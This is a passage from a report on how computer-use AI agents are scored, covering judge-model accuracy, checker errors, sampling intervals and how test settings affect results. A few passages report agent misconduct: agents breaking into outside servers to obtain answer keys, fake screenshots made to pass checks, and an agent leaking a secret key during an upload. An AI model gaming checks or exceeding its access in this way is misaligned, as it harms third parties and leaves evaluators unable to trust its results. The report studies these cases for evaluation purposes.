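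| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, o4-mini as judge | Success rate, GPT-4o as judge | Agreement between o4-mini and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% | 87.0% |
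| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% | 86.3% |

With o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on an average of 85.7% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the judge that used only the last screenshot. Depending on the judge's model, the success rate for the same Operator runs was 58.3% or 71.8%.

The success rate computed from a judge's verdicts can also be nearly right even when many of the verdicts are wrong. For SeeAct, the rate based on o4-mini's verdicts was less than one percentage point from the rate based on human verdicts, yet o4-mini and the human reviewers disagreed on about 44 of 300 tasks. The errors canceled out because o4-mini passed about as many unsuccessful runs as it rejected successful ones.

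*StructAgent* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer judge model, Qwen3.5-27B. It used a similar method and compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 150 runs. The judge got 21 runs wrong, rejecting 14 successes and accepting 7 failures. These errors partly cancelled out, so the success rate it reported was only 7 runs, or 4.7 percentage points, too low.

This level of accuracy was enough in 2025 to separate Operator, at about 60%, from agents at about 30%. It is not enough to compare today's top agents, because a judge that is wrong on one run in seven could easily hide the difference between 95% and 98%. People now put the best agent's success rate at 97.7%.

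Developers can have people judge runs instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes how three people independently judged each of the model's Online-Mind2Web runs. They looked at the goal, the steps and the final answer, and the majority decided. After the benchmark's organizers checked the results, the model's success rate was 69.0%. Testing a model on the full set this way takes 900 human judgments, so it is hard to repeat after every change to an agent.

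### Scoring each step

WebJudge reads the whole run but gives one verdict at the end. OSWorld-Pro, which Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA released in September 2026, scores the steps along the way. Its tasks average 9.2 subgoals, for a total of 2,814. The agent has to complete a task's subgoals in order, because each depends on those before it.

The annotation guidelines include a simple example. The agent must open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change the slide's title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. These are four subgoals. For every step in a run, an annotator answers four questions in a fixed order:

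- Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
- Can the agent complete that subgoal on this computer?
- Did this step make visible progress toward it?
- Did this step complete it?

If the agent clicks the button for a new slide, the step belongs to the second subgoal. If the slide appears, the step counts as both progress and completion. Checking again that the slide is there counts as neither. The annotator also answers "no" to the questions about progress and completion if a program fault or a missing file makes the subgoal impossible.

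The 67,264 human annotations are the answers to these four questions for roughly 16,800 steps. Annotating a single task took one person 5 to 20 hours. A second person labeled the steps independently before the two compared answers, and they agreed closely on all four questions.

Dong and colleagues tested judge models against human labels, then had the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the runs of 14 models. The published model scores come from those runs, which people did not label. The judge receives the entire run in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots. In 94.1% of cases, it agreed with the human label on whether a subgoal was completed, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%).

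The judge was less reliable on the other questions. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 74.7 for recognizing progress, compared with 94.1 for a person, and 61.9 for recognizing whether a subgoal was possible, compared with 91.6 for a person. It tended to label impossible subgoals as possible. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own runs, so it may have favored itself. It ranked four other models above itself, which makes strong favoritism less likely but does not rule out a small bias.

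The headline score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that was possible, so it is as strict as binary completion. Other measures show how the agent got there:

| Model | Tasks with every possible subgoal completed | Possible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
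| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than Opus 4.8 but finished fewer tasks, because the subgoals it missed were spread across more tasks.

Opus 5 scores lower on OSWorld-Pro than on OSWorld, but the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their scoring, so the gap does not show how much the scoring method matters. OSWorld-Pro's tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on versions of Linux that OSWorld does not cover.

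The step labels can point to the cause of a failure. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 78.2% of its keyboard actions. In its runs, it tried to close a window and missed the close button. For Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks made progress. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the judge's errors, and it gives MiniMax's developers a specific skill to work on.

The labels can also reveal wasted steps in a successful run. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the goal. A checker that looks only at the final state would have given that run a full score.

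### Outcome scoring and process scoring

Outcome scoring looks at what the agent leaves on the computer, and process scoring looks at how it got there. The table compares how they are likely to treat the same behavior. The last column refers to the share of subgoals completed, as in OSWorld-Pro:

| What the agent did | Outcome, pass or fail | Outcome, with checkpoints | Process, by subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
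| Stopped after one of nine stages, with no output file | Fail | Little or no credit | Credit for one stage |
| Stopped after eight of nine stages, with no output file | Fail | Little or no credit | Credit for eight stages |
| Reached the right result by an unexpected route | Pass | Full credit | May lose credit for stages it skipped |
| Completed a stage and later undid it by accident | Fail | Loses the affected checkpoints | May keep the credit |
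| Copied the finished file from an answer key | Pass | Full credit | Little credit |

Dong and colleagues emphasize the first two rows. An agent that fails at the start and one that fails near the end can leave the same empty folder, so a final-state checker cannot distinguish between the two. Checkpoints help only if the agent's progress leaves a trace the checker can detect.

Agents can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. In a 2026 OpenAI security incident, agents broke into other organizations' servers to obtain answer keys. A checker that compared only the final answers would have passed these agents.

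Process scoring has its own weaknesses. In OSWorld-Pro, the judge can assign a step only to the current subgoal or the next one, so it could misread an agent that works in a different but sensible order. It also counts a subgoal as complete if any step completed it. An agent that fills in a table correctly and later overwrites it could therefore keep the credit, even though the user would receive a damaged file.

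Process scoring also costs more than checking the final state. A final-state checker is a short program that costs almost nothing to rerun. Judging one run of each OSWorld-Pro task with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting costs about $250, not including the cost of running the agent.

Neither method automatically detects harm outside the task. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a code project as requested but included a secret key from one of the project's files. Such side effects may not change the task score, so XLANG Lab checks for them separately. OSWorld-Pro's four questions don't cover them.

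For most users, the outcome is the better basis for comparing agents, since they need a correct file and rarely care which menus the agent opened. Process scores are more useful to developers who want to know why an agent failed. DeskCraft, by Wang and colleagues, collects both. After each stage, a model looks at the screen and records whether the agent had finished that stage, but this record doesn't affect the result.

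## How often scores are wrong

A checker can fail an attempt that succeeded or pass one that didn't. Researchers have measured both kinds of error by judging recorded attempts again. Scores are also uncertain because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and an agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

### An audit of 150 failed attempts

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, so the failure was not the agent's fault.

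All the attempts were public recordings with screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning. Of these, 57 came from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified, made after the July 2025 repairs. The other 93 came from four web benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; WorkArena, which uses the business platform ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which asks questions that an agent must answer using the open web.

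Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labeled every attempt as a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the attempts: the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. Neither group saw the models' answers or the other group's. For the remaining 46 attempts, the auditors used the label both models had given.

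| Benchmark | Failures audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The causes differed by benchmark. A WebArena checker rejected an agent's correct list of the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a book forum. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. One OSWorld task involved the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data.

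The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WebArena had 5 wrong verdicts out of 23, so its true error rate could plausibly be from 10% to 42%. WorkArena had none out of 24, but its true rate could still be as high as about 14%. For all 150 attempts, the 95% interval is 10.4% to 22.0%.

The raters also disagreed about what counts as success. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the 150 attempts. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, was 0.71. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, the two human groups agreed 85.6% of the time (kappa 0.59), while a human group and a model agreed 76.0% to 81.7% of the time (kappa 0.19 to 0.32). Those 104 include every attempt on which the models disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Still, the raters considered between 7.7% (Claude) and 20.2% (one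 of the human groups) of verdicts wrong, so the 15.3% is less certain than its interval suggests.

The auditors then had the models label the attempts again without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who keeps only text logs would therefore miss many of a checker's mistakes.

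The auditors did not examine passes, which is the audit's largest limit. If 14% of an agent's failures on OSWorld were really successes, as in this sample, a score of 60% should rise to about 66%, but wrong passes could cancel some or all of that increase. The auditors also sampled similar numbers of failures from each web benchmark, regardless of its size, so 15.3% is not the error rate of any one benchmark.

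### Why the agents failed

The other part of the audit concerns the 122 genuine failures. For each, the raters identified the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail:

| Kind of mistake | Failures | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Returning to the same plan without finding an alternative (20) |
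| Carrying out the plan | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong control or position on the screen (9) |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% | – |

In one WorkArena task, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong, Ma and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag such behavior by looking for repeated actions and unchanged screenshots, but they did not test one. The shares are rough because the two models agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa 0.41). Still, the shares fit Artificial Analysis's finding that agents in its office tests rarely failed because of a misplaced click.

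### Strict and lax checkers

A checker that tests for more than the instruction specifies will reject correct work. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task to find cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The instruction gives no time of day, but the checker requires 12 PM on both days. An agent that leaves the website's default time in place could do everything the user asked and still fail.

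A checker that tests only part of what the instruction requires can accept bad work. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user complains that the cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

The reference answer can also be wrong. One task asks for a calculation on a table of prices. Epoch AI got 25.27, but the reference answer is 24.93, so an agent that gives the correct answer fails the task.

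On the web, strict checkers seem to be the larger problem. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four models, and six experts judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The benchmarks' own checkers passed only 55.9% of the attempts the experts considered successful. For example, one WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence, naming Acadia National Park, fails because the checker accepts only the park's name.

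The 44.1% of successes that these checkers missed is consistent with the audit's finding of false negatives in 21.7% of WebArena's failures, because the first figure is a share of successes and the second is a share of attempts marked as failures. The experts judged that the four agents succeeded on about 38% of the WebArena tasks on average. The checkers passed about 26%, and roughly a fifth of those passes were wrong, so they correctly passed about 21%. The missed successes are about 18% of all attempts, or 24% of the attempts marked as failures. That is close to the audit's figure, as expected, because the auditors drew their web sample from the same collection.

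Errors of this size can change a ranking. On WebArena, the checkers gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), but the experts gave GPT-4o the higher rate (42.3% to 33.3%). The checkers had missed far more of GPT-4o's successes than of Qwen2.5-VL's.

### Attempts that wrongly pass

In the same collection, the experts confirmed 83.8% of the attempts that the checkers had accepted, so about 16% of passes were false positives. The share was 21% for WebArena and zero for WorkArena.

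In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to 30 attempts that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labeled successful, and rejected 8. They asked whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they usually counted an unrequested extra, such as buying a warranty along with the product, as a failure.

They also built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which divides a task into criteria and looks for the screenshots relevant to each one. They used it to rescore two agents, Microsoft's Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5, on benchmarks that already use a judge model:

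| Benchmark and agent | Success rate, original judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |

The true rates may be higher than those in the last column. In tests against human labels, the Universal Verifier passed 1% of failed attempts in one set and 8% in another, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. In the same tests, WebVoyager's judge passed 45% and 60% of failed attempts, and WebJudge, the judge for Online-Mind2Web, passed 22% and 40%. Human annotators miss failures too. When they saw the Universal Verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably overlooked a mistake, though others may have deferred to the explanation.

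There is less evidence about passes on desktop tasks. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that can open files and databases as well as look at the screen. They ran it on 814 recorded attempts from OSWorld, WebArena and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, and it disagreed with the official verdict on 81. A second model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the verifier on 51 of these, including 37 of the 57 from OSWorld. If the second model is right, at least 6% of the official verdicts were wrong, but the errors could be false passes or false failures.

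Some wrong passes may come from agents that exploit a checker. GPT-5.5's fake screenshots in WeaveBench and the break-ins to get answer keys in the OpenAI incident show that agents sometimes try to pass the check without doing the task, but not how often this happens. A score alone also doesn't distinguish an exploit from an honest mistake. An agent that zooms a spreadsheet out to 10%, for example, may have learned what the checker accepts or may have clicked in the wrong place.

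### How accurate judge models are

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests of judge models, in which 27 models judged 1,019 attempts from the web, Windows, Linux and Android. Three people had labeled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge model received the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On a subset of 284 hard cases, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. A judge that answered "fail" every time would have done about as well on that subset, because about 70% of those attempts were failures.

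Most errors were in the agent's favor, with wrong passes outnumbering wrong failures by three to one across all the judges and by about two to one for the strongest. This is probably because judges rely on the agent's own account, which is why Xue and colleagues withheld the final message from WebJudge. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changes to the screenshots or their markings affected only 5% to 7%. Lù and colleagues describe one wrong pass in which an agent had to buy a box of cereal and only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

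Asking a judge again, or asking several judges, doesn't solve the problem. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues gave a judge the same attempt twice, with some randomness in its answers, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Requiring a unanimous vote makes scores more accurate but leaves many attempts undecided. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team tested seven open models as judges on 272 OSWorld attempts that people had labeled. The best single judge was right 80.1% of the time, and 82.9% of the attempts it passed were real successes. When the team required three judgments to agree, 89.8% of passes and 93.3% of failures were correct, but the three agreed on only about 65% of the attempts.

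The judge made some mistakes because the screenshots lacked the information it needed. In one task, the agent had to compress an image to less than 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size. Other mistakes happened because the judge lacked information about the software. An agent that had to enlarge the text on the screen magnified the whole screen instead, and the judge accepted this because it didn't account for Ubuntu's separate text-size setting.

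Access to the computer helps with the first kind. On OSWorld, a judge that saw only the final screenshot passed 27.9% of the attempts that the official checker had failed, while the verifier from Sun, Yu and colleagues passed 13.9%, or 28 attempts. The official checker was wrong in about 18 of those 28. Those errors make up about 9% of all the failures in the run, compared with 14% in the audit, but they include only the ones that the verifier exposed.

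A judge can also be much more accurate in an environment built around it. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a training environment with 16 applications, had three people rescore 960 attempts without seeing the judge's scores. They found that 475 of the 480 attempts the judge had accepted were complete successes and the other five were partial successes. They also found 25 complete successes (5.2%) among the 480 attempts it had rejected. A judge's accuracy on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on another.

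### Sampling error

Even if every verdict were correct, a score from a small set of tasks would be imprecise. At the launch of OSWorld 2.0, the best agent completed 20.6% of 108 tasks. For a completion rate p on n tasks, the Wilson method, which behaves well for small samples, gives this interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.206 and n = 108, the interval is about 14% to 29%. The same calculation for a score of 86% on OSWorld's 361 tasks gives 82% to 89%.

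These intervals assume that the tasks are a random sample from a larger set of similar work. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are not a random sample, so the interval describes how much the score might change with another 108 tasks of the same kind, not how well the agent would do in an office.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from whether the benchmark happens to contain easy or hard tasks, which affects both models in the same way. A paired comparison removes this shared uncertainty by using only the tasks on which the models had different results.

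Suppose model A completes 30 of 108 tasks and model B completes 20, a difference of 9.3 points. If they had taken separate tests of 108 tasks each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 20 points, so B might really be the better model. If they took the same test, let b be the number of tasks that only A completed and c the number that only B completed. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The result depends on how much their successes overlap:

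| Completed by both | Only by A | Only by B | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 2 | 3 to 16 points |
| 8 | 22 | 12 | −1 to 20 points |

In the first row, A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. In the second, the models succeed on such different tasks that pairing hardly helps. Readers can make this calculation only if the developer publishes each model's result on each task, since the totals are the same in both rows.

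### What repeated runs add

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single run contains some luck. Averaging several runs reduces that luck but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If V_tasks is the variation between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and V_runs is the average variation between attempts at the same task, the variance of a score averaged over k runs is:

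(V_tasks + V_runs/k) / n

Suppose an agent completes 20.6% of 108 tasks, and its results vary as much between tasks as between runs of the same task. One run gives a margin of error of about 7.6 points either way, and five runs reduce it to 5.9. More runs of the same tasks could not bring it below 5.4. Treating five runs as 540 separate tasks would give a margin of 3.4 points, which is far too small.

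Repeated runs help more when the goal is to compare two models on these particular tasks, because the choice of tasks then no longer matters. They also show how dependable an agent is. If one agent always completes the same half of the tasks and another has a 50% chance of completing any task, their average scores are the same, but a user could learn which tasks to give the first agent. Repeated runs don't correct for a faulty checker, which will reject the same correct answer every time.

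### Faulty tasks near the ceiling

Faulty tasks have little effect on the comparison of weak agents, which fail mostly for other reasons. As agents improve, their genuine failures disappear and the faulty tasks remain. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are invalid, as Epoch AI estimated for OSWorld, and that every agent fails them:

| Valid tasks completed | Score | Share of failures due to invalid tasks |
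|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.0% | 16% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

Between the last two rows, the agent's failure rate on valid tasks falls from 5% to 1%, but the score rises by only 3.6 points, about as much as the sampling error on 361 tasks. Most of the attempts in the 150-trajectory audit came from web agents much weaker than today's best, so its 15.3% figure may well be too low for a leading agent's failures.

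Errors by a judge model also narrow the gaps between agents' scores. If a judge correctly labels a share s of successes and a share f of failures, an agent with a true success rate of p will receive a score of sp + (1 − f)(1 − p). Claude Opus 4.8 correctly labeled 91.1% of successes and 88.9% of failures in *OSReward*. If those rates held everywhere, it would give an agent with a true rate of 40% a score of 43%, one at 90% a score of 83%, and one at 98% a score of just under 90%. The judge would overstate the success rate of the weak agent and understate those of the strong ones, even though most of its errors in the original test may have been in the agents' favor.

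High scores make it easier to check failures by hand. An agent that scores 86% on OSWorld fails about 50 tasks, few enough for two people to read every failed attempt and decide which verdicts were wrong. They would also need to check a sample of the passes, because correcting failures alone could only raise the score.

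## How the test setup changes a score

A score reflects the settings of the run as well as the model. At the launch of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks when it could take several actions per turn and 18.5% when it could take only one. XLANG Lab tested two of its seven models both ways. The last four columns are averages per task:

| Model | Actions per turn | Tasks completed | Partial score | Turns | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost |
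|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | 259,500 | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | $33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | 150,500 | $35.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | 150 | 37,100 | $25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 | 185,900 | $22.3 |
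| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 | 70,800 | $2.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | 179 | 63,000 | $6.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | 174 | 28,900 | $3.8 |

Newer models have since scored higher, but the launch results are still useful here because they show the same model under different settings.

### Step budget

All the runs in the table had a budget of 500 turns. According to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page, the benchmark also scores agents at 150 and 300 turns. The 500-turn budget is meant to reflect realistic long tasks, and the 150-turn budget to show which agents are efficient.

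GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks at all three turn limits because it took only 95 turns on average and often stopped before the work was done. A limit of 150 turns would probably hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 much more, because they averaged 253 and 327 turns.

The budget also matters on short tasks if it is tight enough. Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results includes several models that ran with three different budgets:

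| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

All five agents gained from the increase to 50 steps, but only Sonnet 4.5 and o3 gained much from the increase to 100. Extra steps help an agent that is still making progress at the step limit, but not one that has already stopped or is repeating a failed action.

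### Several actions per turn

When an agent can take only one action per turn, every click requires another call to the model. With batched actions, the model can click a field, type a name and press Enter in a single turn. With batching, Opus 4.8 made about 4.7 tool calls per turn. It made two and a half times as many tool calls as without batching, in about half the turns and at a slightly lower cost.

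Its lead of 2.1 points amounts to about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 gained four or five tasks, though its partial score hardly changed. Both results suggest that batching helps, but each comes from a single run of 108 tasks, so neither is strong evidence.

Batching also changes how many actions a step budget allows. XLANG Lab counts turns, so with a budget of 500, an agent that makes five calls per turn could make 2,500 calls, while an agent limited to one per turn could make only 500. But the agent cannot check the screen between actions in a batch, so if a menu fails to open, the clicks that follow may land on something else.

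*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) measured the effect of batching tool calls on 50 OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% with and without batching, but its average time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds when it had to look at the screen after every action. For Kimi K3, batching reduced the time from 606 to 444 seconds at the highest reasoning setting but increased it from 305 to 358 seconds at the setting below.

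### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before they act. More reasoning uses more tokens, so each turn usually takes longer and costs more. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at three settings on the 50 OSWorld tasks and on 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The scores include partial credit:

| Effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
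|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 1,387 s | $1.9 |
| Medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 2,052 s | $2.9 |
| High | 87.6% | 348 s | $0.35 | 60.2% | 3,059 s | $5.0 |

On the short tasks, more reasoning only made the agent slower and more expensive. On the long tasks, raising the reasoning setting from low to medium increased the score by almost 25 points, but raising it from medium to high added almost nothing. A developer that reports only its best setting can therefore mislead readers about how the model performs at the setting most customers use.

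Too little reasoning can also make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds per OSWorld task and scored 33.6% at low effort, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% at medium effort. At low effort, the agent wrote fewer tokens but called the model 56 times per task instead of 33. It often repeated actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

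At the OSWorld 2.0 launch, XLANG Lab ran the Claude models and GPT-5.5 at their highest settings but ran Qwen 3.7 Plus with reasoning turned off. Qwen's last place in the table may partly reflect that choice.

### Screen resolution and layout

Screenshot resolution determines how much detail the model receives. If the harness shrinks a screenshot to half its width and height, a close button 20 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide, and small text may become unreadable. The harness must then convert the model's coordinates back to the full-size screen, which doubles any error in the position of a click. Larger screenshots avoid these problems but can use more of the model's memory and cost more to process.

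Aggarwal and colleagues tested every agent on a 1920-by-1080-pixel desktop, so their results do not show how much resolution matters. Layout can also affect scores. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), which describes the company's tests of an early computer-use model, reports that moving the Ubuntu dock (the bar of program icons) from the left of the screen to the right slightly improved the OSWorld results.

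### Task-specific prompts

An evaluator can give the agent advice that the benchmark's instructions leave out. For WebArena, OpenAI wrote a different prompt for each type of website. The prompt for the store-management system explained where to find all the product reviews and warned that downloading files would not work. The prompt for the map site told the model to look up unfamiliar places in Pittsburgh.

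The prompts also required the model to keep its answer as short as possible and write distances in the form "5km", with no space. This probably prevented many false negatives, because WebArena's checkers can reject a correct answer written as a full sentence. For OSWorld, OpenAI gave the model the computer's password and told it how to report an impossible task.

OpenAI did not publish scores without the advice, so the effect of the advice is unknown. Some of the advice is what an employer might tell a new assistant, such as which menu contains the sales reports. The advice about answer formats is less relevant to real use, since most people would accept "5 km" with a space.

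### Extra tools and agent systems

The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard has a separate list for models that work without the accessibility tree or special code actions. A second list includes all entries, with columns that show whether a system used the tree, ran code or made several attempts. This separation matters because the software around a model can contribute a large part of the score.

OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own with 100 steps. Agent S2.5, a system from Simular built around o3, scored 56.0% with the same budget, although it used no code actions, accessibility tree or repeated attempts. Four systems built around Claude Opus 4.5 also had very different scores, each from single attempts with 100 steps:

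| System with Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Code actions |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-GUI | 76.3% | Yes |
| HIPPO Agent | 74.5% | Yes |
| UiPath Screen Agent | 67.1% | No |
| Agent S3 | 66.0% | Yes |

If a list ranks models and agent systems together, a reader could easily credit a model with a system's score. Pointer's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.5%, slightly above Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 80.7%. But Sonnet 4.6 by itself scored 72.1%, well below Muse Spark.

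The columns do not fully separate the causes of score differences. Pointer's agent could run code, but it also differed from the plain model in other ways, so its 9.4-point lead does not measure the effect of code alone. An agent marked "No" in the code column may still have used code, because it can open a terminal with the mouse and type commands.

Few verified results now use the accessibility tree. AutoGLM-OS-9B scored 47.3% with it in August 2025, and a version released the next month scored 48.0% without it. The model had also changed, so this comparison doesn't measure the tree's value.

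### Best of several attempts

Some systems attempt each task several times and submit the result that looks best. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% on single attempts and 69.9% when it chose from ten. A user who can run ten copies of the same computer can get this increase. But ten attempts cost roughly ten times as much as one, and a user can't make ten attempts at a task that sends an email or pays a bill.

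A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the checker. It sets an upper limit on what such a system could achieve from the same attempts, because the system must choose without seeing the checker's verdicts. If an agent passes a task in c of n recorded runs, the chance that a random set of k runs includes a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent passes a task in four of five runs. A run picked at random from the five has an 80% chance of being a success, and any two of the five include at least one success.

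More attempts help only if an agent's results vary. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks at low effort. It received full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so always picking the best of the five attempts would have raised its score by only 0.8 percentage points.

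### Dollars per completed task

XLANG Lab reports the cost per attempt, but someone who needs finished work also pays for failed attempts. The average cost of a completed task is the cost per attempt divided by the completion rate. For Opus 4.8 with batched actions, this is $72.4 / 0.206, or about $351. The whole run cost about $7,800 and completed about 22 tasks.

That figure assumes that someone already knows which attempts succeeded. In practice, a person may have to check each one. The last column adds an invented but plausible $20 for every check:

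| Model | Per attempt | Per completed task | Per completed task, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per turn | $72.4 | $351 | $449 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per turn | $33.6 | $185 | $295 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.5 | $196 | $350 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.4 | $52 | $487 |

MiniMax M3 is by far the cheapest of the four models before the cost of reviewing attempts is included. Someone would have to look through about 22 of its attempts to find each success, and with that cost included, Opus 4.7 is the cheapest. The calculation still favors weak models, because the few tasks they complete are probably among the easier ones. It also leaves out the damage that a failed attempt can do.

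Token counts are only a rough guide to cost. GPT-5.5 produced about one-sixth as many output tokens as Opus 4.8 but cost about one-third as much. Prices per token differ between models, and developers also charge for the screenshots and history that the harness sends at every turn.

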